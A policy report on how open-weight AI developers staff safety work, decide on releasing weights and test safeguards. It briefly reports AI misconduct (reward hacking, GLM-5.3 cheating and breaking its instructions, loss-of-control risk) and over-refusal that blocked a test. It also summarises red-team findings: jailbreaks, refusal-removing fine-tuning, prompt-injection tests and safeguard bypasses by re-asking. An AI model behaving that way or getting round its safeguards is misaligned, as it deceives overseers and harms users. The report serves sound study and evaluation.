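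Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, publishes training data and code as well as weights. Safety seems to be part of its ordinary research. The 2024 papers on WildGuard, a guard model, and Tülu 3, a recipe for post-training, share some Ai2 authors. People who work on both can easily use what they learn about harmful requests when training the main model. But they also assess their colleagues' models, and the author lists don't show whether any of them could delay a release.

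### What job advertisements, author lists and departures can show

A job advertisement is good evidence of what a company wanted at the time. It usually lists the duties, required experience and pay, and sometimes the department, but it does not show that the company hired anyone. Reflection's advertisement, for example, does not show whether the company had a safety lead when it published Beam's weights.

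Reflection's description of the role as a "critical gatekeeper" may be sincere, but job advertisements also have to attract applicants, and the phrase will appeal to people who care about AI safety. A rule that managers have to follow, or a known case in which the employee stopped a release, would be stronger evidence that the role has power.

Drawing conclusions from what a company leaves out of its job advertisements is equally risky, because recruiters describe the job they need to fill and have little reason to list everything the department does. OpenAI's safety staff had tested gpt-oss thoroughly enough for other companies to copy their method, but someone who read only OpenAI's two advertisements might conclude that Safety Systems has nothing to do with open-weight models.

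Even the text of a job advertisement can be unreliable, because companies take advertisements down once they have filled a post, and a copy on a job board may be all that remains. One such copy of Reflection's advertisement lists SQL, a language for querying databases, among the "key skills", but Reflection does not ask for SQL in the description. The board explains that it inferred some of the skills from similar jobs. A researcher counting the skills that AI safety teams want could easily include SQL by mistake.

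Author lists show which teams are willing to put their names to results. Meta's reports from April to July 2026 have the same two teams as authors, which suggests that the teams were fairly stable over those months. The contact person changed from Summer Yue in April, to Yue and Nathaniel Li in June (Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, 2026), to Li alone in July (Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026). The lists don't show whether Yue moved to another job or simply handed over the correspondence, or who argued against a release and was overruled.

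Hires and departures are easier to notice, but their meaning is often unclear. When Meta hired the Virtue AI staff in June, Axios took it as a sign that the company was strengthening its security work. On 2 October Meta confirmed that it was letting them go. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that a spokesperson attributed the decision to clashing working styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". The spokesperson also said that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

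That is the employer's account. It may be accurate, or the real reason may have been a dispute about safety or something else. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open thirteen days later, but the two events may be unrelated, since it is not clear that the Virtue AI staff had worked on the model. Counting hires is a poor way to measure a company's safety staff, since a count made in July would have included people who were leaving by October.

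### A dangerous ability discovered a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights in seven days. A tester fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and finds that it can break into a well-defended test network, which no existing open-weight model can do. The tester could be mistaken, perhaps because a badly set-up network made the attack too easy. Somebody has to repeat the test, and a week may not be long enough to do that and train a safer version.

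When a safety problem is found in a closed model, the company might be able to add a filter and still release on schedule. Outside testers found a few ways around Muse Spark's refusals, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI service before launch. Filters are optional with an open-weight model, so the company has to change the weights, postpone the release or accept the risk. It therefore matters a good deal who can order a delay.

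| Company | Who would hear of the finding | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | The Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer; the director can ask for more tests |
| OpenAI, under its 2025 framework | The Safety Advisory Group, then senior leaders | Senior leaders, with oversight by a board committee |
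| Reflection AI | The safety lead | Apparently the safety lead, unless someone can overrule the lead |
| Thinking Machines | The company's own staff, from an outside tester if one made the discovery | The company, which has not named a decision-maker |

Meta's framework describes who can approve a model in two ways. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer, Wang, or the director to ask for further tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Another makes release subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. The passages are compatible if the director can delay a model but only Wang can give final approval. Even so, Wang is the director's superior, and neither passage prevents Wang from deciding that the existing tests are enough.

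A tester who disagreed with Wang could make a formal complaint. In the framework, Meta promises employees a way to report breaches of the rules or serious dangers to the public, anonymously if they wish and with protection against retaliation, though it was still developing the procedure when it published the framework. Every report would go to the internal governance department, the director and the Chief AI Officer, so Wang would see a complaint about Wang's own decision. The governance department could presumably take the complaint to people above Wang, but only a week would be left for the whole process.

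Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, its Safety Advisory Group can recommend a delay, but the company's leaders decide. The Preparedness team would influence the decision indirectly, because it maintains the document that the group and the leaders use to judge the finding.

At Reflection, the safety lead might both test a model and decide whether it passes. That would save time, since the lead could block the model on the day they found a problem. But if the chief executive wanted to go ahead, the lead would have to defend both the test and the decision to stop, perhaps without a colleague who had checked the result.

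An outside tester working for Thinking Machines would have the least direct control. FAR.AI, for example, could report the finding and explain how serious it was, but could not stop the company from releasing the weights. Its agreement with Thinking Machines would determine whether it could warn the public or a government, but the company's account of the tests does not give the terms. Besides publishing the weights or cancelling the release, Thinking Machines could offer the model under monitoring on Tinker, its fine-tuning service, while its staff repeated the test.

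Companies sometimes postpone a launch for safety reasons. In *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*, Kanchwala reports that Zuckerberg said Meta delayed the rollout of Muse to make additional checks. It is unclear whether a tester, the director or Wang requested the delay, or whether Zuckerberg ordered it himself.

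## Safety work at the Chinese developers

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In August 2026, according to Hall, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Outsiders know much less about the people who make these models safe than about their counterparts at Meta or OpenAI. Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax do not seem to have described their safety staff in nearly as much detail as Nvidia does in its job advertisements or Meta does in its framework. Most of the evidence comes from what the companies did before particular releases and from tests by outsiders.

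### What the companies have disclosed

#### Z.ai

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. It used a staged release, in which a company widens access step by step, and reserved the most sensitive features for vetted security partners. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

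Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is built into the weights, so the screening and monitoring constrained people intent on misuse for only about two weeks.

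Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". Both accounts can be true, but a company that trains a model to hack has good reason to plan its safety tests before the training starts.

The card gives detailed scores for cyber ability. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The card has no section on safety tests and does not include what Z.ai's staff or partners found during the two weeks.

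Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Signatories promised to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025. In December 2025, Z.ai was still developing a plan for existential risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

#### Moonshot AI

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the changes scored 90.5 per cent.

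Every copy of the weights has this reduction, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot had kept the model's general coding skills, which are presumably useful for hacking too.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest aim because, if the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could meet it while publishing a model as capable as the most tightly restricted American one. The company also argues that open-weight models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

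#### DeepSeek

In September 2025 DeepSeek became the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The research appeared in *Nature* and covered the R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek's researchers found that open-source models were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. They also described a filter that screens conversations on DeepSeek's own service, and advised others who run the models to add a similar one.

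More recent work concerns agents. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent earns its training reward without doing the task as intended. Reducing reward hacking makes agents behave better for honest users but does little to stop criminals from misusing them.

#### Alibaba and MiniMax

Alibaba's Qwen researchers published Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, with a technical report in 2025. Some Alibaba staff therefore work on safety, but the report does not show who assesses new Qwen models for catastrophic risks or whether those people can influence release decisions.

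Of the five companies, MiniMax has the least public information about its safety work. It does not seem to have named a safety team or published a risk framework. ByteDance, a larger company that owns TikTok, has a new safety department, according to Concordia AI.

### What Chinese rules require

#### Registration and content tests

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must register it and carry out a security assessment. The rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there.

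Officials first drafted stricter rules that required all training data to reflect "core socialist values", which would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, lists 31 risks for providers to test, including political offences, discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of privacy. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and, to limit over-refusal, no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

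Nearly all of this concerns content. The standard also tells developers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or helps them make biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard that followed omitted those risks. Political requirements have become a larger part of China's technical standards, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

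A start-up in Shanghai that uses Qwen's weights to build a public homework chatbot for children must register the chatbot. Under the 2024 standard, the start-up must also build on a registered model. These duties don't apply to a student in Brazil who downloads the same weights.

Someone who downloads the weights still gets a model that Chinese content rules have influenced. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines and found that the model was still censored. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* concludes that the censorship is part of the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's service. A developer has little reason to train one version for China and another for export, so rules for services can affect published weights even if the rules don't mention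 weights. The content rules put much less pressure on developers to prevent catastrophic misuse than to censor content.

#### The AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (人工智能安全承诺, 2024). They agreed to set up safety and risk management teams, according to a summary of the document. They also promised to test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and carry out safety research.

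A promise to have a safety team does not specify how many people it needs, whom it reports to or whether it can delay a release. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. However, companies that signed in Seoul also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, and the Chinese text seems to have no equivalent commitment.

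The Chinese word for safety, 安全 (*anquan*), also means security, and officials use it for political stability too. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the December pledge as a perfect example of an imagined agreement between China and the West. A company could honestly say it has an *anquan* team whether the team mostly checks political content or works on the risk of biological weapons.

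AI Frontiers also reports that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of commitments. Its absence may mean little, because the second round seems to have been a plan for future work, and DeepSeek had reportedly disclosed in July 2025 how it was carrying out its commitments from the first.

#### Newer guidance and proposals

Chinese regulators have started to pay more attention to catastrophic risks. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks and loss of control. The standards committee TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework the same month. The framework is guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes such updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without passing new binding rules.

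In October China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. General-purpose models can do both to some extent, so the effect on open-weight releases would depend largely on how officials classify model weights. Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end these releases.

| Rule | Main concern | Effect on published weights |
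|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | Content | Applies when someone uses the weights for a public service in mainland China |
| TC260-003 standard | Content, with a brief mention of long-term risks | Mostly indirect, through training for registered services |
| AI Safety Commitments | General safety management | Voluntary promises by the companies that signed |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Content and catastrophic risks | Guidance only |
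| Draft export controls | Cyberattacks | Unclear |

Beijing has so far allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials found the risks tolerable. Officials may become stricter with stronger models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that China may introduce a tiered system, presumably with heavier duties for riskier models.

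### What independent tests found

#### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai applies on its service. It tested the safeguards of closed American models with the developers' filters switched on, because the public uses those models with the filters in place. The comparison therefore reflects the safeguards a user of each model would face more than how well each company trained its model to refuse.

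CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

The staff then had the model work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. In each task it received a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 turns, probably because nobody had told it the exploit was for a crime. Its training seems to have taught it to recognise malicious wording better than dangerous work. Security researchers also do this kind of work legitimately.

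This helps explain an apparent contradiction with another test. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. CAISI's biology results were less stark, with GLM-5.2 answering sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones.

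GLM-5.2 did well in one respect, resisting malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads. CAISI put such instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and tried 31 publicly known ways of making an agent obey them, none of which worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood more attempts by an automated attacker than other open-weight models did, though fewer than the closed American models. This resistance protects ordinary users, whose agents have to read messages from strangers.

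The main published test of GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from a competitor, Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got round the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous, but CAISI's September assessment supports part of its case, since it found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model up to then.

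Irregular, a security company, also tested GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions. The second result matters even to a deployer with no malicious users, because an agent that ignores its instructions can do damage in ordinary use.

#### Kimi and DeepSeek

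Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model from which Moonshot had filtered cyber data, on simulated corporate networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that it performed as well as Claude Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it or use a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42.

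These results show that a company can remove a good deal of cyber data and still publish a model that is very capable at hacking. They do not show that the filtering failed, since the unfiltered version might have done even better. They also suggest that Moonshot relied on the filtering and did little to teach the model to refuse hacking tasks.

Moonshot had given governments a chance to look at an earlier model before it published the weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model between those dates (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days is enough for a preliminary assessment, but it leaves a developer little time to retrain a model if the testers find something serious.

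DeepSeek seems to have missed an opportunity to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro to resist a publicly known attack. *Security Stress Test*, by researchers at FAR.AI, describes a jailbreak for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 that somebody had shared on social media and that worked unchanged on V4-Pro. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, the British institute found that users could get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by asking again.

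#### Tests by Chinese organisations

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested fifteen models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two were presumably rated high. CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so deployers cannot use those results to choose a safer model, though the developers may have learned how their own models did.

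CAICT observed that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The difference is shrinking, since CAICT has added frontier risks to its main safety benchmark. Concordia AI also monitors frontier risks, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

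A determined attacker could do more with the weights than these refusal tests show, so CAISI calls its own results a lower bound.

### Work that the companies have not published

A company may do safety work without publishing a report on it. Z.ai spent two weeks evaluating GLM-5.3 with security partners, so results must exist, but the model card contains none. Before that, according to CAISI, Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards, agent security or cyber ability.

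DeepSeek reportedly conducted an undisclosed evaluation of its models for frontier risks, including risks to public safety and social stability. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, cites a South China Morning Post report that relied on unnamed sources. The scope and date of the evaluation are unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment.

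Experts cited in the same article say Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. That is plausible, because a Chinese company that announced its model could help someone attack a power station would alarm its own government as well as foreign critics. But DeepSeek has not given this explanation, and it did publish unflattering results in *Nature*. A company might also stay silent because its tests were poor or it had few people to write them up.

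Unpublished safety work is of little use to a deployer, whatever the reason for keeping it private. Ubicloud, a hosting company, pointed out that closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8 come with detailed safety reports. It then paid for its own tests of two Chinese models and one American model, and published the results as *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The American model was Nvidia's, so the problem is not limited to Chinese developers.

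### The House committee chairmen's findings

Many American companies already run these models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of an investigation they had begun in April (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They examined Airbnb, DoorDash (a food delivery company) and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor). They found that businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

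Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. The models run on infrastructure in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba therefore has no contractual duty to help if the assistant malfunctions, and Airbnb's own staff are responsible for testing and filtering.

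The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to trace, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three American companies immediately responded to a request for comment.

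The evidence is strongest on how companies use the models, because the committees obtained documents and briefings from the companies themselves. It is weaker on hidden dangers. The chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is possible but hard to check. Their conclusion about GLM-5.3's hacking ability relies partly on Anthropic's tests, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's findings.

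The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, finding out where companies already use them, and building up American open models. Barring federal contractors from using Chinese models could reduce American dependence on Alibaba or Z.ai, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading the models' weights.

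## How companies decide whether to release the weights

Before a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, it should know which results would stop the release. Its frontier safety framework is meant to set a limit for each risk, specify the safeguards required above that limit, and name the people who approve the model. Meta is a useful example because it released both closed and open models within about six months.

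### From test results to a decision

Meta chooses its tests by working back from possible catastrophes. Its Advanced AI Scaling Framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For each, staff and outside experts describe "threat scenarios" that could lead to disaster. In one, an AI system helps someone break into an organisation with ordinary security at much lower cost than without advanced AI, and the attack causes many deaths or a large financial loss. Staff then work out which abilities the model would need and choose tests for them.

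To assess the risk of cyberattacks, Meta first gives the model simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent of the challenges in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and need not test further. Even a model that usually fails can trigger further testing, because one that succeeds in only 13 per cent of its attempts at a challenge has a 75 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten.

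A model whose early test results raise concern gets a provisional rating of "high" and then faces realistic tests, such as attacking a company-sized network with standard defences. Completing one attack in ten attempts, without triggering an alert, can be enough to confirm the rating. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the original Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in CyBench, a common hacking test, at the first attempt. It scored zero on the ten attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. Meta rated its cyber risk moderate or lower.

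| Rating before safeguards | What it means | What Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not contribute substantially to a threat scenario | No specific safeguards against these catastrophes |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to one | Safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower before release |
| Critical | Developing the model further could contribute substantially to one, or releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and safeguards could not prevent this in the planned release | The same safeguards before release, and further development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |

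Chief AI Officer Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a rating. Staff then add safeguards, test them and judge the remaining risk before Wang approves the release.

The release decision depends heavily on what Meta counts as a sufficient safeguard. For biology, Meta gives the example of BioTIER, a test made up of requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under typical attacks. A model could therefore meet this standard while giving unsafe answers to more than half of a skilled attacker's requests. Muse Spark, as deployed in Meta's own service, refused 98 per cent of BioTIER requests, well above the 80 per cent minimum.

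### What changes when the weights will be public

Meta uses the same ratings for open and closed models but assumes a stronger attacker for open ones. It assumes that an attacker can send requests and try jailbreaks on either kind of model, and can also train an open-weight model further. Meta therefore promises that before it publishes any weights, staff will run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which they train the model in the dangerous subject itself.

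Companies that release the weights also have fewer safeguards to choose from. Meta rated the original Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because its tests could not rule out that the model would help someone carry out an attack. It reduced the rating to moderate or lower by training the model and setting up the service to refuse dangerous requests, looking for users who kept making them, and monitoring behaviour over longer periods.

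If Meta had published those weights, the only remaining safeguard would have been the refusals trained into the model, which can be removed. To approve an open version under the same rules, Meta would have needed evidence that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, or a safeguard that survived further training.

### Meta's releases from April to October 2026

Meta published its first set of rules, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in early 2025. Under those rules, if a model reached critical risk, Meta would stop developing it and restrict access to a few experts, according to *Meta Takes a Cautionary Approach With AI Policy Document*. The April 2026 version allows development to continue with safeguards, but it adds loss of control to the risks it covers. Meta also began publishing safety reports on its main models.

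Meta's earlier rules already implied that it would not publish everything. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took them to mean that Meta would withhold the weights of a dangerous model and perhaps offer the model as a service. The post also called the cyber threshold very high and the listed safeguards unpromising.

Meta had released its Llama models openly, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). On 10 August, Zuckerberg published an essay on Meta's approach to AI. Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, alongside the essay and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's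 *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Users of Meta's own products |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | The same users, and outside developers through an API (a connection to Meta's service) |
| August | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | Anyone, with public weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Developers through Meta's API, and users of its coding tool |
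| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, with public weights |

Muse Spark Open is the promised version 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta released it nine weeks after the promise and did not explain the timing in its announcement. By then Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3 and the stronger Muse Wonder, both of which appear in its *Muse Wonder* (2026).

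According to Kitson, Wang said in October that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This fits the order of the releases, and Muse Spark's high biological rating would have been a good reason to keep it closed in April. But Wang was speaking generally, six months later, and cited performance as well as security. His remark is also in some tension with Zuckerberg's suggestion on the Sources podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

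#### The evidence for opening Muse Spark

In the announcement, Meta justified the release by citing the extra safety post-training and the fact that the model had met the release thresholds in its renamed framework. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results; the full evaluation report was still to come.

The announcement does not include the model's rating before safeguards, so readers cannot tell from it how Meta dealt with the biological and chemical risk it had found in April. Better tests may have shown the danger was smaller than feared, the extra post-training may have been hard to remove, or the renamed framework may have different thresholds.

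Meta may also have compared the model with others that people could already download, though it does not give this as its reason in the announcement. In April it tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on "bottlenecks", difficult steps that a model might help an attacker get past. On biological threats Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the best open model 56.3. On chemical threats the scores were 66.7 and 53.3, and on carrying out an operation both scored 92.0. Releasing Muse Spark's weights might therefore have added little biological risk but some chemical risk.

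In its April framework, Meta promised that when it released the weights of a closed model, it would promptly update the model's safety report. Publishing the full report after the weights may still meet that promise, but if outside experts then find a mistake, Meta can no longer fix it in every copy of the model.

### Staged release at Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines has a simpler rule, which is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It suggests starting with a service for a small group, then opening a monitored service to everyone, and only then considering public weights. During this process, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model, and vetted researchers could inspect its internal workings.

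Each stage is supposed to inform the next decision. If defenders use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, the manufacturer can fix it before criminals get the same help. If the company then monitors public use of the model, it can see what kinds of misuse occur. A model can stay at one stage for years, or move on once society's defences have improved.

Meta also widened access to Muse Spark in steps, from its own products to an API and then to public weights, but it introduced a newer version at each step. What it learned from monitoring one version was therefore only partial evidence about the next.

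The main weakness of Thinking Machines' rule is that it gives no measure for "supports". The company acknowledges that it has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause a release or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Two of its employees could therefore agree on every test result and still choose different stages. Outsiders can check a published score against Meta's percentages, although the percentages themselves are debatable.

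### Nvidia's risk scores

Nvidia's rules are more general, because they also cover products such as image recognition and self-driving cars. Besides the five levels that determine who approves a product, Simkin and colleagues describe a score for each hazard:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other values from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The total runs from 1 to 64. Nvidia's engineers calculate it before and after adding safeguards.

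In Nvidia's example, a malicious prompt makes a model produce disinformation. The risk score starts at 49 and falls to 5 after engineers block harmful prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add a hidden watermark to its output. The formula cannot produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so the numbers are presumably illustrative. A person who runs downloaded weights can leave out all three safeguards, which would return the score to near 49. Simkin and colleagues accept that a developer has fewer ways to reduce risk when a model is available for download, but they do not work through an example.

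Nvidia has released newer Nemotron models since it wrote that it was not developing frontier models. It promised to review the document regularly, but it is unclear whether the company has revised it. The statement could remain true for a long time even if Nvidia's models improve a great deal, because under Nvidia's definition an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by several months does not count as frontier, however dangerous it is. If a model did show frontier abilities before release, Nvidia would at first restrict its weights to essential staff.

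### The argument from marginal risk

Thinking Machines justified publishing Inkling's weights largely by arguing that the marginal risk was low, meaning that the release would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models. A report by NTIA, an American government agency, also considers marginal benefits, since a model that adds little danger may also add little value.

**A company should judge a release by the difference it makes.** A model may be able to explain how to attack an old web server, but withholding it would not remove the same explanation from textbooks. This test seems right but incomplete, because the company still has to decide what to compare the model with.

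**Criminals can already download models that are about as capable.** A criminal who is refused one model can therefore use another. But a new model may be more useful to criminals even if it is no more capable. It might run on a cheaper computer, or accept photographs of laboratory equipment. Thinking Machines looked at whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harm easier.

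**Tests show that the new model adds little, even without its safeguards.** This is the hardest step to establish. A finding that two models perform about the same may only mean that the test was too short. On a 50-question test, luck alone could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points between two models that each answer about half the questions correctly. Testers would need about 1,250 questions to detect a true difference of 4 points with reasonable confidence, if the two sets of results were independent.

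**The release has benefits that justify the small added risk.** Businesses can adapt the model, researchers can study it, and people can use it without sending private data to its developer. The size of these benefits depends on the model. If an equally good model is already available, a company can't easily argue that its release gives criminals nothing new but greatly benefits everyone else.

If all four claims are true, publishing the weights is reasonable. The argument is strongest for a model well behind the best open ones and barely applies to a model that is ahead of them. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

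### Ten releases that each add a little

The best-known objection to this argument is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose unskilled criminals who try to break into hospital networks succeed 2 per cent of the time without AI. Ten companies then publish models one after another, each raising the success rate by 4 percentage points. All ten follow a rule that allows a release if it adds no more than 5 points to what the best existing open-weight model makes possible, so every release is allowed and the success rate reaches 42 per cent.

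| Latest open-weight model | Success rate | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – |
| First | 6% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Fifth | 22% | 4 points | 20 points |
| Sixth | 26% | 4 points | 24 points |
| Tenth | 42% | 4 points | 40 points |

Every release passes, but 420 out of 1,000 attempted attacks now succeed instead of 20, and more people will probably try once attacks have become this easy. The rule doesn't prevent this because each release raises the baseline for the next one.

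Supporters of open weights can reply that holding back one model would have changed little. If the sixth company had kept its model private, the seventh would have published a similar one soon afterwards. That may well be true, and it is a fair defence of the sixth company. But the other nine could say the same, and one company's restraint would have changed little only because the others released their models. A short delay also has some value if hospitals use it to repair their software.

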